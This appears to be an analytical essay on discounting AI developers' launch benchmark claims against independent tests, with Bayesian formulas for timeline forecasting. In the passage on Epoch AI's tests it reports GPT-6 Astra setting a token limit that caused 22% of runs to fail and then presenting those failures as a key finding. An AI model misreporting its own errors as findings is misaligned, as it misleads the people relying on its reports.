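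Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on a wide range of topics and lets them decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly that the model answered wrongly instead of admitting it did not know. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, answers 236 wrongly and declines 164, its hallucination rate is 236/400 = 59%, although it answered only 24% of all the questions wrongly.

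With this denominator, a model can make fewer errors and still get a worse rate. If a second model got 800 questions right, got 130 wrong and declined 70, its rate would be 130/200 = 65%, even though it made barely half as many errors as the first. The rate is best read together with accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on accuracy in the same test, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

OpenAI's denominator is harder to establish because its launch post lists the 4.2% under "Internal hallucination benchmark" without defining it. The post also describes a test of whether the model makes misleading claims about its own capabilities, and reports that Astra did so about a third as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. This matches the published rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol, a ratio of 2.9. If this is the test behind the number, 4.2% is probably the share of all test cases in which Astra misdescribed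 what it could do. That denominator would include cases in which the model behaved well, whereas Artificial Analysis excludes every question the model gets right.

Both rates can therefore be correct. A model may rarely claim abilities it lacks and still guess often when asked for an obscure date. OpenAI's kind of test is more relevant to someone who delegates work to the model and relies on its account of what it did, while the other test is more relevant to someone who asks it for facts without checking them. Neither rate measures how often an ordinary answer contains a false statement.

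Astra did improve on Sol in both tests. Artificial Analysis measured a fall from 92% to 51%, while Astra's accuracy rose by four points.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Most benchmarks need tasks that a computer can set and mark quickly, which favours well-defined problems with clear answers. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) attributes the weak link between benchmark scores and economic effects to this bias. Its example is GDPval, a carefully built OpenAI benchmark of tasks from many occupations. Models matched industry experts on it soon after its release, but the economic effects remained small.

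Epoch AI instead gave models work that its own staff do. In February 2026, one of its researchers tested them on three tasks: rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model, writing an article from supplied data, and publishing an article online. The models failed at all three. The researcher gave Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments on its article over two rounds, but still would have preferred to rewrite it from scratch.

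The institute then expanded the test. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round with 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research project design. Each of six models got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would. Each model had one attempt at each task, without human help.

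Epoch AI graded the models' work against a rubric of the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failing mark, because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of those tasks.

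The requirements a model misses may also be the hardest ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Under a rubric, it could earn credit for running the experiment and writing it up, even though its main conclusion was wrong.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November with *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, under the heading "A new standard for professional work". *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested it and five other models, and none met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher. The two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, so a forecaster using only the index would not have expected this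 gap.

On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to check its own work would not have solved the problem. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre as well as Epoch AI expects a contractor to. Whether a model can do the job therefore depends partly on the employer's standard.

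Epoch AI dropped a basic charting task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and the institute now partly automates that step. If it removes tasks once models can do them, models will almost inevitably fail all the remaining ones, so the finding that none passed is less informative than it seems.

The test is also small. Suppose the November round had 11 tasks, like October's, and a model's score typically varies by 20 points from task to task. The standard error would be about 6 points (20/√11) for each model's average and about 8.5 points for the difference between two models' averages, which is half of a 17-point gap. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because the tasks were the same for both models, but a different set of tasks could still produce a noticeably different gap.

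Finally, one research institute's work is not typical of the economy, and its staff set the standard they graded against. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports a different ranking on a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, despite poor results in software engineering. These tasks are not typical of the economy either, because Kan, Megalaa and colleagues chose fields where they expect the most capable models to be worth paying for.

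Both rankings may be sound if GPT-6.2 Astra is better at hard specialist problems than at working out what an employer wants. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the model that way and reports that most user feedback was negative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more to do to make the new models pleasant to work with. This evidence is informal, but it fits Epoch AI's finding that models do worse on open-ended tasks.

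### Why outside testers disagreed about GPT-6 Astra

Outside testers had also disagreed about the original GPT-6 Astra in September. Artificial Analysis scored it at 61 on its Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called it "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance" in a statement OpenAI included in its launch post. OpenAI's own table listed the Artificial Analysis scores as 61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for Sol.

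Kamradt was describing ARC-AGI-3, which measures how efficiently a model learns unfamiliar games. Astra beat Sol by 55 points on that test, even in the standard harness. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists the nine other tests that the Intelligence Index combined. They cover scientific questions, programming, customer support, long documents and office work.

On those nine tests, Astra's gains and losses roughly cancelled out. It rose by six points on Humanity's Last Exam and improved greatly on hallucinations, but lost two or three points each on customer support, scientific programming and long documents. If all nine tests counted equally, a six-point gain on one would raise the index by only 0.7 points, and three two-point losses would cancel it. A gain on a test outside the index, such as ARC-AGI-3, does not change the index.

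Many people thought the flat score showed a fault in the index. The Korean journalist 서 (2026), in *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?*, contrasts Astra's joint fifth place with the praise it received, including Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's statement that human-level AI had arrived. The Decoder argued that existing benchmarks did not measure Astra's real progress. The dispute mattered in South Korea because the government had used the index in a competition to choose developers of national AI models.

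The critics had a point. One of the index's nine tests was GPQA Diamond, where leading models had little room left to improve. The index also did not yet include AA-Briefcase, a newer Artificial Analysis test in which models work on simulated projects lasting several weeks. Astra scored about 80 points higher than Sol on that test. On the usual Elo scale, the kind used in chess, that lead means graders should prefer Astra's work to Sol's about 61% of the time.

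But the index already included office work, through GDPval-AA, a version of OpenAI's GDPval. Astra's score on it fell by about 80 points, roughly as much as its score rose on another test of professional tasks. The conflict with early impressions of the model is not a good reason to dismiss this drop, since enthusiastic users may have tried mainly the things Astra does well.

Artificial Analysis revised the index on September 4, the day after its Astra result. The new version added AA-Briefcase and a test on long professional documents, dropped GPQA Diamond, and doubled the weight of private, held-out tests to 40% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Astra was now four points ahead of Sol. The company had been preparing a larger revision for months and said it had held back changes to keep the index stable during major launches. Astra's lead depended on which tests the company included, though the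 timing of the revision doesn't show that the company gave in to critics.

The choice of measure also affects which model comes first overall:

| Outside measure in September 2026 | Astra's lead over Sol | Top model |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, old version | 0 points | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, new version | 4 points | Claude Fable 5.1 |
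| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 2 points | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 points | GPT-6 Astra |

The scales differ, so four points on one index are not equivalent to four on another. Fable 5.1 led Astra 66 to 61 before the revision, but Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) found both models at 53 a few days later. Anyone who compared Astra's old 61 with its new 53 would wrongly conclude that it had got worse.

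Results within an index can also conflict. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of Epoch AI's index but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167. Astra's overall score was then 166, but Mantell and Stewart listed it at 169 by late October, so even an independent score for a named model can change after its release.

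### Treating an outside score as evidence

An outside tester has less reason than the developer to want a high score, but it still has to choose the tasks, the marking rules and how much each task counts. Its score is therefore evidence to consider alongside the developer's launch score, and the developer is not wrong simply because the two differ.

It helps to write out in full the claim a score supports, including the comparison group or denominator. For GPT-4, the claim would be "scored higher than about 62% of first-time test takers on a general law exam", and for GPT-6.2 Astra, "guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly". OpenAI's 4.2% cannot be written out this way with confidence, so it is safer to use it only to compare Astra with Sol on the same test.

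A reader can then look for the independent test closest to the decision they face. An employer wondering whether a model can work unsupervised will learn more from the tasks that models failed in Epoch AI's tests than from a general index, and even more from trying the model on a few of the company's own tasks. An index is convenient for comparing models broadly, but the separate scores behind it are worth checking, since large gains and losses may cancel out in the total.

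## Setting the weight of a launch number in a timeline forecast

A forecaster usually has to decide how much weight to give a launch number before any outside score exists. A weight of 1 means accepting the number outright, and a weight of 0 means ignoring it until someone else runs the test. Most launch numbers deserve a weight in between, which a short calculation can produce from the checks on version, questions, computing, harness and funding.

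### From a claim to an estimate

How much weight a launch number deserves depends first on what is being forecast. Predicting when a laboratory will first have a system capable of research mathematics requires the best attainable result, whatever it costs, while predicting when AI will change how mathematicians work requires the ordinary performance of released models.

The forecaster then writes down what they expected before the announcement, as a mean m and a standard deviation s. This is called the *prior*. It can come from the trend in earlier models' scores or from the same model's results on other tests. Amin, for example, fitted a line to 34 models' scores on two tests:

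GPQA Diamond score = 0.513 × SWE-bench Verified score + 46.4

The line's predictions typically missed by 8.2 points. For a model that scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified, the line gives a prior of 87% on GPQA Diamond, with a standard deviation of about 8 points. Most of Amin's data came from developers, so a forecaster who wants to predict an independent score should lower this prior by the amount that developers' scores usually exceed independent ones.

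The forecaster needs two more numbers for the claim, y. The *bias*, b, is how far the forecaster expects such a claim to exceed the quantity of interest on average. The *error* is the typical size of the miss after subtracting the bias, and its square is the variance, v. A known advantage, such as a majority vote among 64 answers, mainly increases the bias. An undisclosed setting also increases the error, because the forecaster doesn't know how much it helped.

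The new estimate is

m + w(y − b − m), where w = s²/(s² + v)

The part in brackets is the surprise left after correcting the claim for bias, and w is the share of that surprise the forecaster accepts. The value of w is close to 1 when the claim is much more precise than the prior and close to 0 when it is much less precise. The formula follows from Bayes' rule when both uncertainties are normally distributed, and the variance of the new estimate is then (1 − w)s².

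### The calculation for o3

Suppose a forecaster in December 2024 expected OpenAI's next model to score 6% on FrontierMath, with a standard deviation of 5 points. OpenAI then announced a score of 25%.

If the announcement had fully documented a run of the model that customers would get, at settings they could use, the forecaster might have assumed no bias and an error of 3 points, which is about the standard error of a 25% score on 180 problems. The weight would then be 25/(25 + 9) = 0.74, and the estimate would be 6 + 0.74 × 19, or about 20%.

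For a headline result with undisclosed settings, the forecaster might assume a bias of 5 points and an error of 8. The weight falls to 25/(25 + 64) = 0.28, and the estimate becomes 6 + 0.28 × 14, or about 10%. The same announcement moves the forecast by 14 points in one case and 4 in the other.

The second result matches what Epoch AI measured four months later, but this is no evidence for the method. The inputs are illustrative, and they were easy to choose with hindsight. Changing one of them at a time shows how much the answer depends on them:

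| Change to the headline case | New estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 9.9% |
| Bias of 0 instead of 5 | 11.3% |
| Bias of 10 instead of 5 | 8.5% |
| Error of 4 instead of 8 | 14.5% |
| Error of 12 instead of 8 | 8.1% |
| Prior standard deviation of 3 instead of 5 | 7.7% |
| Prior standard deviation of 10 instead of 5 | 14.5% |
| Prior mean of 3% instead of 6% | 7.8% |

The formula multiplies the bias by w, so at a weight of 0.28, five extra points of bias lower the estimate by only 1.4 points. The forecaster's confidence in the prior affects the estimate more. Other models scored below 2% on FrontierMath at the time, so a prior of 2% with a standard deviation of 2 points would have seemed reasonable. With that prior, the headline result raises the estimate only to 3%, which is much too low.

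A forecaster can catch a prior that is too narrow by dividing the surprise by √(s² + v), the typical size of a surprise under the forecaster's own assumptions. In the well-documented case this gives 19/5.8 = 3.3, and a ratio that large should occur less than once in a thousand claims. After such a result, the forecaster should suspect the prior or the description of the claim before trusting the formula. In the headline case the ratio is 14/9.4 = 1.5, which is not unusual.

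Bell curves also fit badly near the ends of the scale. A prior with a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points puts about a one-in-nine chance on scores below zero. For scores close to 0 or 100, it is better to convert everything to logits and convert the answer back at the end.

### Why a surprising result needs a larger correction

Suppose a developer has 30 test results, and luck shifts each one with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the results differ from a forecaster's expectations only by luck, headlining the one furthest above expectation overstates the model's performance on that test by about 6 points. If the model's true performance on each test also differs from expectation, with a standard deviation of 5 points, that result will exceed expectation by about 12 points on average. Luck accounts for 9/34 of the variance, so about 3 of those 12 points are luck,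 whereas luck adds nothing on average to a typical result.

With a weight of 0.74, the formula already removes about 3 points from a 12-point surprise and a quarter of a point from a 1-point surprise. A forecaster who has set the prior and the error honestly does not need to add a further correction because the developer picked the best of many tests.

The extra bias accounts for choices the developer made in running the headline test. If the developer ran the test ten times and published the best score, the formula cannot detect that selection. With run-to-run variation of 1.4 points, as for GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond, the published score would be about 2 points too high. Trying different harnesses or amounts of compute can add far more, so both the bias and the error should be larger for a headline result than for an ordinary row of the table.

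A forecaster can estimate both numbers from past gaps between launch scores and independent ones, but a short record can mislead. OpenAI's score for o3-mini on FrontierMath was 21 points above Epoch AI's. Subtracting 21 points from OpenAI's 25% for o3 would have given a forecast of 4%, less than half the score Epoch AI found.

### When the independent score arrives

The same formula applies to an independent score, with the previous estimate as the new prior. This works only if the errors in the two scores are unrelated, and they often aren't.

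Suppose a developer and a tester both report 25% on the same questions, each with an error of 3 points. Their errors are correlated because both scores depend on which questions were chosen, which accounts for about 72% of the variance in a single GPT-5 run on GPQA Diamond. With that much overlap, the two scores together move the o3 forecaster's estimate from 6% to 20.5%. One score alone would move it to 20%, and two scores with independent errors would move it to 22%. The tester's score is still valuable because it largely rules out the possibility that the developer used a special version or setting, but it adds little to the estimate of the model's ability.

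When the scores conflict, choosing one can be better than averaging them. A forecaster who had moved to 20% and then saw Epoch AI's 10%, with its standard error of 1.8 points, would get about 13% by applying the formula again, a number that no test supports. The conflict is about three times as large as the forecaster's assumptions allow, which suggests that OpenAI's number measured something other than the released model. It is better to return to the original prior and use only the score that measures the right quantity, which gives 9.5%.

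A forecaster can also count the same launch number more than once, because news stories repeat it, an index may include it, and experts change their forecasts in response to it. For example, a forecaster who updates on a benchmark score and again on an index that contains it has counted the score twice.

### How long the claims took to come true

A gap in test scores is hard to use in a forecast of dates, so it helps to know how long customers had to wait for the announced capabilities.

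OpenAI announced o3's 25% score on FrontierMath on December 20, 2024. It released GPT-5, which matched that score in Epoch AI's tests, about seven and a half months later, on August 7, 2025, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5*. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 25% at medium effort and 27% at high effort in Epoch AI's usual harness. A medium-effort run with ten times the token limit scored 29%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also scored 29%, in a single run that Epoch AI did by hand. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can search the web, scored 27%, but OpenAI conducted those runs and Epoch AI only graded them.

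Released models took longer to match the launch score on ARC-AGI-1. In December 2024, o3-preview scored 76% even at its lower compute setting, while Epoch AI lists the later GPT-5 at 66%.

Google released its Gemini video in December 2023. It gave paying users live voice conversations in August 2024, about 8 months after the video, and began adding live camera video in spring 2025, about 16 months after it.

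These delays are short compared with the uncertainty in most forecasts of human-level AI. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A delay of seven and a half months is 3% of the twenty years between those dates. The survey predates reasoning models, and a forecaster today may have a much narrower range, but even if the two dates were only five years apart, the delay would be an eighth of that gap. But the same delay can change the answer to a question about which score a released model will reach by the end of the year.

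Differences between index scores can be converted into time in a similar way. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, one point represents about 26 days of progress. GPT-6 Astra's index score has been given as both 166 and 169, a difference of about two and a half months.

Mixing inflated and uninflated scores in one trend distorts a forecast more than inflating every score equally. Suppose an index rises by 14 points a year and a forecaster wants to know when it will be 50 points above its true current score. The correct answer is 3.6 years. If every score is 5 points too high, the slope is unchanged and the forecast is about four months too early. But if the forecaster draws a line through two scores a year apart and only the later one is 5 points too high, the slope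 becomes 19 points a year and the forecast falls to 2.4 years, more than a year too early. A trend line should therefore use one kind of score throughout, even if that kind is slightly biased.

### How forecasters treat developers' scores

Epoch AI's index does not accept launch numbers for most of its benchmarks. Of the 59 benchmarks, Epoch AI runs 13 itself and takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards. It accepts developers' own scores for the other 14, which are mainly older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. o3's 25% on FrontierMath could not have entered the index, because Epoch AI runs that benchmark itself. Nor could Maverick's Arena score or Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, because the index includes neither benchmark. A score like Gemini Ultra's 90% on MMLU could be included.

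The index also has rules that address some of the other problems. It combines results only for models with the same name and release date, so a preview version's scores don't count toward a later product's. It leaves out models with fewer than four benchmark scores, and it adjusts for random guessing and for known errors in a test.

When a model has scores at several effort settings or from several providers, Epoch AI uses the highest, because it wants to capture the upper end of each model's abilities. This suits a forecast of the best attainable result. But it also creates a small selection effect, as does OpenAI's rule of reporting the maximum at any effort, so the index may overstate what customers get at ordinary settings.

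Forecasting questions depend just as much on such rules. Websites that collect predictions settle each question by written criteria, and a question that accepts a company's announcement asks about something different from one that requires an outside run. "When will an AI first score more than 25% on FrontierMath?" has at least three defensible answers:

| What counts | Date |
|---|---|
| A developer's announcement | December 20, 2024 |
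| A released model on the corrected test | Apparently April 16, 2025, or earlier |
| A released model in Epoch AI's harness on the original test | August 7, 2025 |

The April date is when o3 was released. Epoch AI now lists o3 at 33%, probably on the corrected version of Tiers 1–3. This higher score does not confirm OpenAI's 25%, since the December system would presumably also have scored higher on the corrected questions. A forecaster who disagrees with the crowd on a benchmark question should read the criteria first, because the disagreement may be about which results count rather than about AI.

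### Chollet's forecast after Astra

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks and co-founded ARC Prize, has publicly changed his expectations after two OpenAI announcements. In December 2024, after the o3-preview result, he wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He noted that ARC-AGI-1 scores had taken four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o.

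The other change followed Astra's launch. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), summarizing a report in The Decoder, says Chollet described progress as twice as fast as expected and brought forward a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most kinds of task. The article gives no new date, so the size of the shift is unknown.

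A participant in a Hacker News discussion involving intenex quotes Chollet as writing in February 2026 that developers would come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in "about one year". Astra did so seven months later, if adapter scores count. In the standard harness, the best model had reached only 81% by November, so by that measure Chollet's prediction may turn out to be about right.

The evidence behind Chollet's update was strong in most respects. ARC Prize ran the test itself, on hidden games, with a released model. Chollet also seems to have used the stricter result. TNW notes that he gave the standard-harness score as 66% in a post, slightly above the published figure but far below 99.9%.

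Other forecasters have two reasons to change their timelines less than Chollet did. First, the February prediction was conditional, since Chollet expected scores to rise quickly if large companies began to target the benchmark directly. If they did, the early result partly reflects their effort on this kind of game and is weaker evidence about general ability. Second, broader measures rose less. A line that starts at o1-mini's index score of 137 in September 2024 and rises by 14 points a year reaches about 164 by Astra's launch. Lee puts Astra at 166, only slightly above that trend.

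TNW reports that Mike Knoop, ARC Prize's other co-founder, wrote of the same results that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Knoop's statement is compatible with a shorter timeline, since AGI can be closer than expected without having arrived. A forecaster who has already updated on Astra's 62.7% should treat Chollet's shift mainly as an expert's reading of that number and give it little further weight.

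### Whether to discount heavily

The argument for heavy discounting is that the developer controls what readers see and profits if people are impressed. A reader could also infer from OpenAI's silence about o3's settings that they were probably unusual, since OpenAI would have had good reason to disclose ordinary ones. But companies also keep such details secret from competitors, so the inference is weaker than it would be in a field where everyone normally publishes them.

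The argument against is that surprising claims have often been early rather than false, and a forecaster who keeps dismissing them will fall behind. Three well-known cases show how much of each announced jump remained in a later or stricter outside test:

| Claim | Earlier score | Launch number | Outside score | Share of the jump that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on FrontierMath | 2% (best earlier models) | 25% | 10% | 35% |
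| o3 on ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o) | 87.5% | 60.8% | 68% |
| Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 99.9% | 62.7% | 60% |

These shares depend on the starting points. GPT-4o was not OpenAI's strongest model by December 2024, and Astra's share falls to 47% when measured from the best earlier score, Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. Even so, a substantial part of every jump was real. These cases became famous because the gap was large, so headline results in general probably hold up better. The cautious calculation for o3 counted only 4 of 19 points, or 21%, which would have been too low in all three cases.

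Scores obtained with a lot of computing can also indicate what later models will do with less. In the October 2025 study, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the same 290 FrontierMath problems 32 times. A single run solved 29% of them. The share solved at least once rose to 39% after four runs, 45% after 16 and 46% after 32. The extra runs show which problems the model can sometimes solve, and the next models may solve those reliably. They would be of little use to a customer, who would not know which of the 32 answers was right. In early 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% overall, according to Epoch AI, slightly more than the share GPT-5 solved across all 32 runs.

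Discounting launch claims too heavily can make a forecast too low, as Epoch AI's index shows. Models without built-in reasoning improved by 6 points a year on the index. A forecaster who dismissed the first reasoning models as marketing in September 2024 and kept to that rate would have started from o1-mini's 137 and expected a top score of about 149 in September 2026. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, more than a year earlier, and Astra was 17 points above the forecast. The o3 announcement was one of the first strong signs of the faster trend, so a forecaster who ignored it because the 25% figure was misleading would have lost useful information.

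Forecasts that have since come due have had more mixed results. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported a projection that a model would score 70% on FrontierMath's main tiers in the first half of 2026. The projection was right about the models' ability, but no model could have reached that score on the test as it then stood. Epoch AI now puts the error rate in those tiers at 43%, which implies a maximum score of about 57%. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% was therefore about 88% of the maximum. After the correction in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored about 88% even on Tier 4, so a model had almost certainly passed 70% on the easier tiers by the deadline.

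The same faults made Epoch AI too pessimistic. It found that the models had together solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. Allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, it concluded that about a fifth were probably out of reach for current models. With an error rate of 43%, the models may already have solved nearly every problem that could be solved. Independent scores can therefore be biased downward, and a forecaster who corrects only the developer's numbers will underestimate the models.

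Chollet's one-year prediction for ARC-AGI-3 came true early in one harness and is still open in the other. A Hacker News participant fairly objected to treating an offhand remark as a precise measure of acceleration. Neither this prediction nor Epoch AI's projection overestimated the models, but these are only two forecasts, both from people close to the benchmarks. FrontierMath's lead mathematician, by contrast, overestimated o3, expecting it to win an easy gold medal at the mathematical olympiad.

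The evidence supports treating the level of a launch score differently from the direction of progress it shows. Customers often couldn't reproduce launch scores for months, so a forecast of what a released model can do next quarter should heavily discount a poorly documented headline result. For a forecast that looks several years ahead, it matters more that someone achieved the result at all, and adding a delay of 8 or 16 months is a better correction than ignoring the result.

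The estimate is best made without adjusting for the consequences of a mistake. A government agency planning safeguards may lose more by preparing too late, while a company choosing software may lose more by buying too early. Both can use the same estimate and act on it at different points. If the agency shortens its forecast to be safe, nobody else can use it, and the agency may forget how much caution it has added.

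### How far to move for each kind of claim

The weights below assume a prior with a standard deviation of 5 points and a forecast about what customers can get. A less certain forecaster should give the launch number more weight. The biases and errors are starting judgements, and a forecaster with a record of past gaps between launch claims and later tests should replace them.

| Claim | What to check | Bias and error, in points | How far to move |
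|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score on an established test | Exact model name, number of questions | 1 and 2 | 86% of the remaining surprise |
| Headline result with full details of a usable setup | Attempts, tokens, cost per problem | 0 and 3 | 74% |
| Headline result with undisclosed settings | Footnotes, shading, a second and lower score | 5 and 8 | 28% |
| Score from an experimental or unreleased version | Whether the ordinary version has its own score | 10 and 10 | 20% |
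| Score from a special harness | An older model's scores in both harnesses | The older model's gap, and 10 | 20% |
| Demonstration video | Prompts, cuts, number of attempts | No score to enter | Accept that the shown steps are possible, but barely change the expected success rate |
| Announced discovery that outsiders have checked | Whether it is new, how many problems the model failed | No score to enter | Almost fully for the result itself, much less for the success rate |
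| Announced discovery that nobody has checked | Who could check it, and how soon | No score to enter | A little now, and the rest as specialists report |
| Independent score for the right model and settings | Failed requests, token limits, errors in the test | 0 and the standard error | Usually more than 80%, replacing a launch number that measured something else |
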